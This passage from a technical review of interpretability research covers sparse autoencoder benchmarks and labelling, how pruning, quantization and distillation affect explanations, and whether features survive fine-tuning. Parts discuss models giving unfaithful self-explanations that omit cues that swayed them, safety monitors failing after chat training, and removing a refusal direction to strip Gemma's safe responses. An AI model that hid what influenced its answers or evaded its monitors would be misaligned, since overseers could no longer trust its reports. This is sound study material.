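A dictionary can be useful even without proof that its features are the model's own, as long as it performs some task better than simpler methods do. Two common tasks are detecting a property of a text and steering what the model writes.

The simple method for detection is logistic regression on the raw activations, trained on human-labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues compared it with classifiers that use a few sparse features. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the sparse classifiers did worse when labelled examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts. A dictionary of meaningful concepts should help most in these conditions, because a classifier that starts from the right concept has less to learn. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found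 much the same in 2025 on a safety-related detection task and gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The result also depends on how good the simple method is. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which sparse features beat a classifier that used only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that combined activations from the whole text, the apparent advantage shrank.

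One way to steer a model, called difference in means, is to average its activations on texts that have a property, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the difference to its activations as it writes. The AxBench study by Wu and colleagues found that steering with sparse features worked less well than either difference in means or asking for the property in the prompt. In a separate test, Lamsiyah and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write in a chosen language and scored both the language and the relevance of its answers. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on sparse features. The two scores come from different layers, so the use of sparse features may not account for the whole gap.

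These comparisons show that sparse features are not generally the best tool for known properties. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are units the model actually uses. A difference in means can combine everything that distinguishes French text from English text, while a model might store that information in dozens of genuine features, none of which would steer it well alone.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong dictionary

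Developers use a standard set of tests called SAEBench to compare autoencoders. Chanin ran six of these tests five times each on the same autoencoder, with different random seeds. For label accuracy, he calculated that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If that threshold also applies to the autoencoders in the Korznikov study, the 0.02 gap between the fully trained and soft-frozen ones is barely large enough to be reliable.

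Two of the tests had more serious faults. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for other categories. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, and two runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features associated with gender are switched off. With 500 features switched off, scores on both tests fell as the autoencoders trained, so a developer who relied on these scores would choose a less trained autoencoder.

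Chanin also trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those only measure reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who ran such a test once could easily adopt a variant that scored best by chance.

To test whether the scores track quality at all, he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on them and constructed a perfect dictionary containing the 4,096 most frequent features. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores from classification with a few sparse features tracked quality much better, correlating at 0.48 to 0.87 with the dictionary's similarity to the true features. But this test leaves little room to measure improvement,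 because nearly every autoencoder classified single features with more than 99% accuracy using 16 of its own, even though the average cosine between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends dropping the two faulty tests, which would remove some of the evidence developers have used to choose between designs. He couldn't check label scores with artificial features, because those features have no text for a label to describe.

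### Labels that look right

In automated labelling, one language model writes a label for a feature and another scores it, often with no outside check. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score doesn't show what failed. The autoencoder may have learned a feature that responds to unrelated passages, or split mathematical terms between two features for no apparent reason. Or the feature may be fine and the label wrong. For example, a labeller looking for a common topic could miss that a feature active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" responds to misspellings. Developers can fix a bad label by rewriting it, but they have to retrain the autoencoder to fix a bad feature.

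Kim and colleagues' system compares labels from three generators, scores them in three ways, and directs researchers to features worth checking by hand. A classifier then learns from the researchers' judgments to sort the remaining features. Agreement between labels is limited evidence that they are correct, since language models may all overlook the same pattern. This is partly why Kim and colleagues keep people in the process.

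A correct label can still mislead readers about how much a feature covers. Reading passages that activate a "harmful requests" feature doesn't show which harmful requests it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They used example passages instead of labels so that an inaccurate label wouldn't lower the measured sensitivity.

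Of the features tested in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

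Only about 6% of the well-labelled features missed half or more of the passages, but a good label doesn't show whether a particular feature is reliable. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for a million. Among smaller dictionaries, it fell with size for all seven designs tested. These averages exclude rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features sampled from the largest dictionaries.

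Average scores also treat every feature as equally important. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's features by dominance, meaning a feature's average share of the total activation. They gave a language model a feature's label and three passages, and asked it to order the passages by how strongly they activated the feature. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing.

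Zhang and Wang interpret this as hidden polysemanticity in the features that matter most. But the difference is small, and a feature could be harder to describe because it is broad rather than because it has several meanings. Tests on artificial data with known concepts give their interpretation some support, since the dominant features there were also less likely to be active for only one concept.

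They also found that dominant features were more likely to have near-duplicates. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same token. A researcher tracing a circuit through this dictionary might describe two separate causes when the model uses one direction in both contexts.

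### The case for dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Lamsiyah and colleagues review ways to improve the dictionaries themselves. Some methods sample more text about rare concepts, which a dictionary trained on ordinary text tends to miss. Others use encoders that come closer to finding the best sparse combination of features for each activation.

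The best argument for dictionaries is that they can find concepts nobody has thought to look for. Logistic regression and difference in means both need examples with and without a property, so someone has to suspect the property first. An autoencoder needs no labels, which is how Google DeepMind's team came across its features for factual knowledge. Researchers can then collect examples and test such a lead with an ordinary classifier, so a feature doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful.

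Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They advise starting with a well-tuned classifier on the raw activations to detect a known property, and trying a direction taken directly from the activations for steering, before training an autoencoder. They see a stronger case for an autoencoder when it provides a vocabulary that researchers can reuse across many questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in precision or cost. They set a higher standard for claims about mechanism. If a targeted edit changes behaviour as predicted, they count that as moderate evidence, and stronger evidence requires testing other pathways that could have produced the same change.

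This is a sensible guide to choosing tools, but it sets a lower standard for dictionaries than their early proponents did. A dictionary can be valuable as a list of promising leads even if its features are not the model's own units.

### What is wrong with the method and what is wrong with the recipe

The random-network result applies to any decomposition that researchers judge by average label scores, because the weakness is in the score. They could score neurons or transcoder features the same way, although Korznikov and colleagues haven't tested transcoders and don't claim their numbers would carry over. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a decomposition has found the right dictionary. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random seeds.

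Other failures depend on the design of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which spreads a fixed total of active features across a batch of inputs, captured about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The deficit that Zhang and Wang found in dominant features was clear for BatchTopK and TopK but not statistically significant for JumpReLU, possibly because of the sparsity settings they used.

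TopK works well only when it is set to roughly the right number of active features, as the earlier experiment with 128 known features showed. Its recovery fell to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others, as they are in text. The other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four found mainly the most common features, so missing rare features looks like a general problem for current autoencoders. This matters for safety because dangerous behaviour may be rare in the text used to train them.

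### Models with known features

Researchers know the correct features when they test an autoencoder on artificial activations, but these tests assume that models store sparse combinations of directions. An autoencoder could pass every such test and still fail on a language model that works differently. Models that play chess or Othello provide a more realistic test, because researchers can work out the board position from the moves and check whether the autoencoder's dictionary contains it. But researchers only expect the model to represent the board position, and the model may use other features that nobody has listed.

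OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers offer another way to test autoencoders. Researchers already know which channel in one of these models records the type of quotation mark that opened a string. They could train autoencoders on that model's activations and check whether the channel appears as one feature, as several fragments or not at all. If they identified more such mechanisms, they could calculate what share of a real model's known parts an autoencoder recovers.

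For larger models, one team could train pairs of models on data that are identical except that one model's data include a planted concept. Some of the concepts would be common and others very rare. A second team would choose its autoencoder's design and settings without knowing the concepts. If the autoencoder's features describe what training put into the model, one should match the concept in the model that learned it, and none should match it in the model's twin or in a random network. The matching feature should also respond to nearly all new examples of the concept, and removing it should change the behaviour that depends on the concept. If autoencoders found the planted concepts only after the second team had learned what they were and adjusted the settings, there would be little reason to trust autoencoders on models whose concepts nobody knows.

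## What pruning, quantization and distillation do to explanations

A sparse autoencoder describes the model whose activations it was trained on, but users often run a different version of that model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out that people who deploy open models routinely compress them to save computation, often after researchers have analysed the original. They can easily check whether the compressed model is still accurate. Several recent studies have tested whether the explanations also stay the same when it is.

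### Removing attention layers

Pruning deletes parts of a trained model that seem to contribute little, such as single weights, neurons or whole layers. Gao and colleagues made their models sparse during training, so training could organize each model around its few connections. A model pruned after training was not organized this way, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to interpret.

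Tropeano and colleagues pruned Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3. Each model has 32 or 36 attention layers. They ran the models on a small sample of general text and compared each attention layer's input with its output. They then removed the layers that changed their input least, one at a time, until 16 were gone. They kept the feed-forward layers because removing many of them makes models less accurate. In earlier work, removing eight feed-forward layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.534, while removing eight attention layers lowered it only to 0.697.

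The eight datasets were three sets of multiple-choice questions, three sets of texts to classify by sentiment, and two sets, BoolQ and RTE, that require comparing two pieces of text. For 200 items from each dataset, the researchers produced explanations with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, a sampled version of SHAP. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored the explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

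A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points, but the explanation scores were much less stable, for example LIME's scores for Llama-3 on BoolQ.

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
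| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer left accuracy at 0.82 but reduced comprehensiveness by more than three quarters. Removing three more layers brought comprehensiveness nearly back to its original level. The model with all four layers removed also lacks the layer removed first, so the absence of that layer can't by itself explain the low score. Comprehensiveness also fell and recovered on ARC Easy, OpenBookQA and RTE, though by less, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset.

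Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This happened in all 16 combinations for Mistral and for each Qwen model, but in only 8 of 16 for Llama-3. Qwen-3 8B declined more gradually on BoolQ. After 12 layers were removed, its accuracy fell from 0.866 to 0.811 and its comprehensiveness from 0.603 to 0.410, while its sufficiency rose from 0.211 to 0.387.

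Four annotators also each marked the words they considered relevant in eight texts per dataset. The attributions' agreement with these marks stayed broadly stable as the researchers removed layers. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that a pruned model's explanations can remain plausible while becoming less faithful, in which case a user would notice nothing wrong. The evidence for stability is weak, though, because the annotators marked so few texts and agreed poorly with one another on most datasets. The comparison may therefore be too coarse to detect a change.

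### How much of the fall is real

Tropeano and colleagues caution that pruning tends to lower a model's confidence, which lowers both scores, so part of the fall in comprehensiveness may have nothing to do with the explanations. Lower confidence can't fully explain the result for Llama-3 on BoolQ, because sufficiency rose when comprehensiveness fell. Removing the words LIME ranked highest affected the prediction less, and those words alone also supported it less well.

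However, a different artefact could produce that pattern. At nearly every cut-off, the sufficiency test removes more of the text than the comprehensiveness test. If the pruned model keeps its answer when a little of the text is removed but loses it when most of the text is removed, it would have low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency whichever words the explanation ranked first. The deletions can also remove parts of the instructions, because the researchers ranked the tokens of the prompt along with those of the text.

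The sentiment results are even harder to interpret. Llama-2 classified 49% of the film sentences in SST-2 correctly before pruning and at every pruning level listed, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. Yet its comprehensiveness was 0.108 before pruning, 0.233 with four layers removed, −0.012 with 12 removed and 0.246 with 16 removed. When Llama-3 lost 16 layers, its accuracy fell to roughly chance on all three sentiment datasets, while its comprehensiveness rose on all three. These increases probably don't mean that the model became easier to explain, since it could no longer do the task.

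Tropeano and colleagues suspect that short labels are part of the reason faithfulness can fluctuate when accuracy doesn't, because the probability of a single token is sensitive to small disturbances. They found this mismatch in 24 of 30 combinations for sentiment, but in none of 30 for multiple-choice questions, whose labels are longer. The multiple-choice scores are therefore probably more reliable, and for those questions accuracy was a better guide to faithfulness. On ARC Easy, for example, Llama-3's comprehensiveness was 0.200 originally and 0.207 with 12 layers removed. It fell to 0.123 with 16 removed, by which point accuracy had dropped from 0.815 to 0.564.

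The study is therefore good evidence that pruning can change explanation scores without changing accuracy, but weaker evidence that the explanations themselves got worse by the amounts in the table.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and most other weights shift a little. GPTQ, a common method, chooses the rounding that should affect the model's output least. AWQ protects the weights to which the activations are most sensitive. The bitsandbytes library keeps unusually large values at higher precision.

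Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested how these methods affect self-explanations in six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models explained their answers in free text and wrote counterfactuals, which are edited inputs meant to change the model's own answer. On automatic measures such as fluency and similarity to explanations written by people, average quality fell by up to 4.4%. Average faithfulness fell by up to 3.9%.

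One of their faithfulness tests is the cue test of Turpin and colleagues, which an explanation fails if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. The table shows how often quantization changed the result, as a percentage of all cases:

| Method | Became unfaithful | Became faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 8.2 | 6.4 |
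| GPTQ, 4-bit | 16.9 | 5.1 |
| Average | 8.5 | 4.7 |

On average, the share of faithful explanations fell by about four percentage points. Much of that drop comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Under 4-bit GPTQ, its share of faithful explanations on eSNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fell from 90% to 42%, and it fell about as far on the other two datasets. Without the 4-bit GPTQ row, the averages are 6.4% and 4.6%, a net loss of less than two points.

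The collapsed model's accuracy on eSNLI rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, and its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. CC-SHAP is a second faithfulness test, which checks whether the input tokens that contribute to the answer also contribute to the explanation. The two tests disagreed in the other direction for Llama3-70B. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, its CC-SHAP score on eSNLI fell from 0.74 to 0.28, while its rate on the cue test fell only from 87% to 83%.

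These disagreements make it hard to say that quantization damaged faithfulness in general. A model that ignores the cue passes the test automatically, so Qwen2.5-14B may have become more easily influenced by the cue without becoming worse at explaining its answers. The 8.5% average may include many such cases.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the free-text explanations, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.13 across models and datasets. Forty-eight participants rated explanations from three Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence, and generally preferred those from the original models. For the 72-billion-parameter model's counterfactuals, average trust fell from 4.3 out of 5 to between 2.9 and 3.4. The sample was small, with 30 texts and as few as two raters per explanation, and such ratings measure plausibility. Wang and colleagues also had three language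 models rate the same explanations and found no statistically significant correlation with the human ratings, so a developer who relied on a language model's ratings could miss a change that users notice.

If memory is limited, a large quantized model may still be the better choice. The 4-bit weights of Qwen2.5-32B take up roughly 16 gigabytes, about as much as the 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-7B (roughly 14 gigabytes). The larger model passed the cue test more often on all three datasets and with all three 4-bit methods.

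### Why the neurons can look unchanged

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (August 2025), Singh and Sajjad reported more reassuring results about quantization. They compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of several models, most with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with the 16-bit originals. They counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on every text in a dataset. In the first layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, 21.5% of neurons were dead at all three precisions. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, didn't change substantially either. They saw no reason to avoid quantization.

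Both studies can be right, partly because Singh and Sajjad counted neurons without checking which ones they were. If a fifth of a layer's neurons are dead both before and after quantization, they may not be the same neurons, and the rest may not function as they did before. Some of Singh and Sajjad's other counts did change. In Mistral's first layer, 513 neurons contributed strongly to predictions at 16 bits, but only 142 did at 4 bits.

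They also studied one-token answers, whereas a self-explanation can run to a hundred tokens or more. Suppose, for illustration, that quantization changes the most probable next token in 1% of positions. A one-token answer would then stay the same 99% of the time, and a 100-token explanation only about 37% of the time. A reworded explanation can be just as faithful as the original, so this shows only that explanations have more chances to change.

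The quantization method also matters. In the later study, the bitsandbytes versions had a modest net loss on the cue test, and the collapse occurred with GPTQ. Singh and Sajjad used only bitsandbytes.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracks individual sparse autoencoder features instead of counting neurons. In one evaluation, 6-bit quantization slightly improved a model's ability to predict text, yet only 51.3% of the active features survived. Strongly active features usually survived, and weak ones were most at risk. This figure may overstate the change in the model, because an autoencoder sets weak coefficients to zero, so a small shift could remove a feature. The loss is still a practical problem for anyone who uses the original model's dictionary to monitor the quantized one. Pruning damaged similar features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) likewise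 examines whether a dictionary trained on the original model remains valid after pruning.

### Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a larger one (the teacher). The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities, or it may train on answers and explanations the teacher has written. Neither method requires the student to reach its answers the way the teacher does. For instance, DistilGPT-2 has 6 layers and its teacher, GPT-2, has 12, so components in the teacher's upper layers have no direct counterpart in the student, as *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) points out. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) instead tries to transfer a known mechanism by matching particular attention heads in the student to heads in the teacher.

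Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, compared ways of training a student to explain its answers. The teacher, Llama-2-13B, wrote explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. The students were Google T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters. In multitask training, the student learns to answer when the prompt carries one label and to explain when it carries another. In counterfactual training, it learns to answer correctly from the question alone, but to give a wrong answer when the prompt includes a wrong explanation that supports that answer. Some students had both kinds of training, and some of those learned from explanations that the teacher had first criticized and rewritten.

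The table compares the other students with those that had only counterfactual training, whose explanations had a baseline rating of about 4.04 out of 5:

| Training | Accuracy, small student | Accuracy, large student | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | +12.7 points | +6.2 points | +0.14 |
| Both | +7.9 points | +6.5 points | +0.11 |
| Both, rewritten explanations | +10.3 points | +4.3 points | +0.28 |

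Multitask training gave the most accurate small student, and for the large student it was about as good as both kinds of training together. Rewriting the explanations made the large student about two points less accurate and had no reliable effect on the small one. But students trained on the rewritten explanations got the best ratings from the 117 participants, who each judged 12 explanations on five qualities. The differences between students were statistically significant for two qualities, completeness and contrastiveness (explaining why one answer is right and not another). The effect on the overall rating was small. For comparison, participants in the United States gave ratings about 0.54 points lower than those in the United Kingdom.

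Hendriks and colleagues recommend combining all three techniques when explanations are critical. Their results don't fully support this, because they didn't test a student trained on rewritten explanations with multitask training alone. Adding counterfactual training to multitask training didn't improve the ratings, so the simpler combination of multitask training and rewritten explanations might do just as well.

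The study also can't show whether distillation made explanations better or worse, because it compares students with one another, not with the teacher. The participants didn't judge faithfulness either. In multitask training, one part of the objective rewards correct answers and another rewards explanations like the teacher's, but nothing connects the two. The teacher wrote its explanations after seeing the correct answer. A student can therefore learn to justify the right answer well without describing how it found that answer, much like the system with an added explanation component that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

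Counterfactual training makes a student model's answer depend on an explanation in the prompt. Hendriks and colleagues report that earlier work found it made student models more faithful and consistent. People who read only the finished explanations could not notice this improvement, so their low ratings aren't evidence against it.

### What the three operations have in common

People who compress a model choose what to keep by its effect on activations or outputs. Tropeano and colleagues removed the layers that changed their input least, GPTQ limits the damage to the output, and in distillation a student learns to reproduce its teacher's output. None of these criteria measures whether the model keeps the mechanism behind an answer or describes that mechanism accurately. If many mechanisms can produce the same answers, as sceptics about unique explanations argue, a compressed model can give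 the same answers as the original through a different mechanism.

Quantization to 8 bits changes each weight only slightly, whereas a distilled student can have entirely different weights from its teacher. An explanation of the original model is therefore most likely to hold for an 8-bit copy, while a student needs explaining from scratch. The cue test results fit the claim about 8-bit copies. With 8-bit methods, 8 to 9% of explanations switched between faithful and unfaithful, compared with 12 to 22% with 4-bit methods.

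The largest losses occurred in isolated versions, such as Llama-3 without one attention layer and Qwen2.5-14B under 4-bit GPTQ. Neither loss was predictable from accuracy or from the results of similar versions. Llama-3 scored well again with four layers removed, and the other four quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B passed the cue test on eSNLI about as often as the original. A company that wants to rely on a compressed model's explanations would have to test the exact copy it uses, because a small average loss across models doesn't rule out a large loss in that copy.

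### How to tell a real loss from an artefact

The most informative check for attributions would be to test the original model's explanation on the pruned model. Researchers could delete LIME's top words for the original Llama-3 from the pruned model's input, and compare the result with deleting the pruned model's own top words. Both lists would be tested on the same model, so its confidence and its reaction to damaged text would be the same for both. If the original's list lowered the pruned model's confidence more, LIME's explanation of the pruned model would have missed words that the model relies on, and the loss would be real. If the pruned model's own list lowered its confidence more than both the original's list and a random one, the lower score would probably come from the model's confidence or its handling of damaged text.

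For self-explanations, researchers could take only the questions where the cue changes both the original and the quantized model's answers, and count how often each model mentions the cue. This would separate how easily a model is swayed from how often it discloses the influence. They could also have observers use a model's explanations to predict its answers to related questions, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues. If observers predicted the quantized model's answers better from the original model's explanations than from the quantized model's own, quantization would have harmed its ability to explain itself.

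The pruning and quantization results would each be more convincing if they held for several compressed copies. Researchers could remove a different single layer from Llama-3, or rerun GPTQ with a different sample of the text it uses to choose its rounding. If the low scores disappeared, they would reflect a fault in one copy rather than a general effect of pruning or quantization. For distillation, researchers would first have to score the teacher's explanations on the same questions, because the study of T5 students provides no baseline for measuring a loss.

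## Does an explanation survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour. Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further on conversations to make a chat model or on something narrower, such as arithmetic. Researchers who have already traced circuits and labelled features in the earlier version would like to know how much of that work still holds, because repeating it after every update would take a lot of effort.

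### Strengthened, reused or new

A base model might have a "boredom" feature that lowers its rating of a film review. If a company fine-tunes the model on customer complaints, the feature might lower ratings more than before, and the old explanation would still be right apart from the numbers. The feature might instead start to respond to late deliveries, which would make its label wrong even if its direction hadn't changed. Or the model might gain the ability to detect sarcasm, which the old explanation would leave out.

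If training strengthened a mechanism, the old circuit should still produce most of the behaviour when researchers run it inside the new model. If training gave a feature a new use, the same direction should be active on different inputs, and changing it should change the new behaviour. A new mechanism is harder to establish, because researchers have to show that the base model had nothing like it. A direction that the base model's dictionary can't reconstruct may be new, but the dictionary may also have missed it in the base model. Fine-tuning could also connect old features in a new way, which a comparison of dictionaries wouldn't reveal.

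### An old circuit in three new models

The best-known evidence for strengthening comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Llama-7B texts such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", with seven boxes in all, and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that was as accurate as the whole model. Some heads compute the right object's position in the list, others pass this position to the end of the text, and a last group uses it to look up the object. When the researchers replaced the position heads' outputs with those from another text where the right answer was, for example, third, the model tended to name the third object in the original text.

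They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, by training small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, by ordinary fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 |

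Llama-7B's original circuit of 72 heads recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads score close to zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. But Llama-7B had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning, so the percentage overstates how much of the improvement the circuit explains. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 0.16, and the original circuit accounts for only 0.06 or 0.07 of this. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the description of the mechanism still held, but the original list included less than half of the heads involved.

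In a further test, the researchers ran the same prompt through Goat-7B and Llama-7B and copied the output of one group of heads from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Copying the look-up heads brought Llama-7B up to Goat-7B's accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because those heads carry the answer itself. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which is better evidence because it could work only if both models encode position in a compatible way. The study covers only attention heads on one task, and the researchers say that more tasks and models would need to be tested to find out whether the result is typical.

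### Applying the old dictionary to the new model

Researchers can also test whether a base model's sparse autoencoder still works after fine-tuning. They run the same text through the fine-tuned model, record its activations at the layer the autoencoder was built for, and use the autoencoder to reconstruct them. They then compare the reconstruction error with that of an autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model. They can also feed the reconstructed activations back into the fine-tuned model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

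In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested, for three pairs of models, whether an autoencoder trained on the base model also works on the chat model. For Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder raised the chat model's loss barely more than the chat model's own autoencoder did. However, the usual score is lenient because it compares this increase with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing them raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an autoencoder that raised the loss by 0.1 would still count as recovering almost 99% of the difference. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing the activations is an unrealistic baseline.

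The old dictionaries also failed to rebuild unusually large activations, which occur mainly at the start of a text and at line breaks. These make up less than 1% of activations but caused errors that spread, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of most tests. Even without them, transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. The researchers repaired the Mistral dictionary by training it on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one. They didn't check whether the repaired features were still interpretable.

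Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the new model from the effect of new text in six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Most of the increase in the variance that the base dictionary left unexplained came from the new text. Switching from web text to conversations raised this variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%.

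However, a dictionary can rebuild the new activations well while using different features. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations diverged most. The features active in both models made up between 10% and 50% of those active in either. Each activation uses 100 features, so roughly 18 to 67 of them stayed the same. These figures probably overstate the change, because the researchers chose tokens with large differences.

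Their experiment on refusal is more convincing. Gemma-2-2B's chat version declines harmful requests, and earlier work had shown that a single direction controls this. Galichin and colleagues used the base model's dictionary to list the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, making one list for the base model and one for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the chat list's combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's combination cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat list's combination made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the base list's.

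They conclude that chat training put existing features to a new use. The results fit this, but the better of the two combinations still missed nearly three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length, so chat training may also have created something new. Either way, a safety team that had built a monitor for harmful requests from the base model's 64 features would be watching mostly the wrong features after chat training, and would have had little warning from the reconstruction error.

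### One dictionary for both models

Training a separate dictionary on each model and comparing the two doesn't work well, since most features fail to recur even when researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning one dictionary for both. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes a single list of coefficients, z. It then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

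ĥ_base = b_base + D_base z

ĥ_chat = b_chat + D_chat z

Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty

λ · Σⱼ zⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

where dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are the directions of feature j in the two models. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to length zero, because keeping it would add to the penalty without reducing the error. Researchers therefore look for new features by comparing the two lengths.

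Lindsey and colleagues called their first comparisons very preliminary and said many of the features made no sense to them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often polysemantic. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so when space in the dictionary is limited, training keeps an exclusive feature only if it covers many cases. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use, and giving them a weaker sparsity penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

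### Features that only look new

The penalty can also make an old feature look new. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, that its coefficient is 1 whenever it is present, and that λ is 0.6. If its base direction has length b, the cost on the base model's side is

(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b

Giving the base direction its correct length of 0.3 adds 0.18 to the training loss, while setting it to zero adds only 0.09. Training therefore removes the direction, and the feature appears to be exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage.

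Minder and colleagues also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 to the penalty. Two separate features also add 1 + 1, so the penalty does not favor the single feature, even though it is the accurate description. They found such pairs, with the two directions exactly parallel.

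Their check, called latent scaling, takes a supposedly new feature and asks what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β zⱼ dⱼ,chat − h_base‖²

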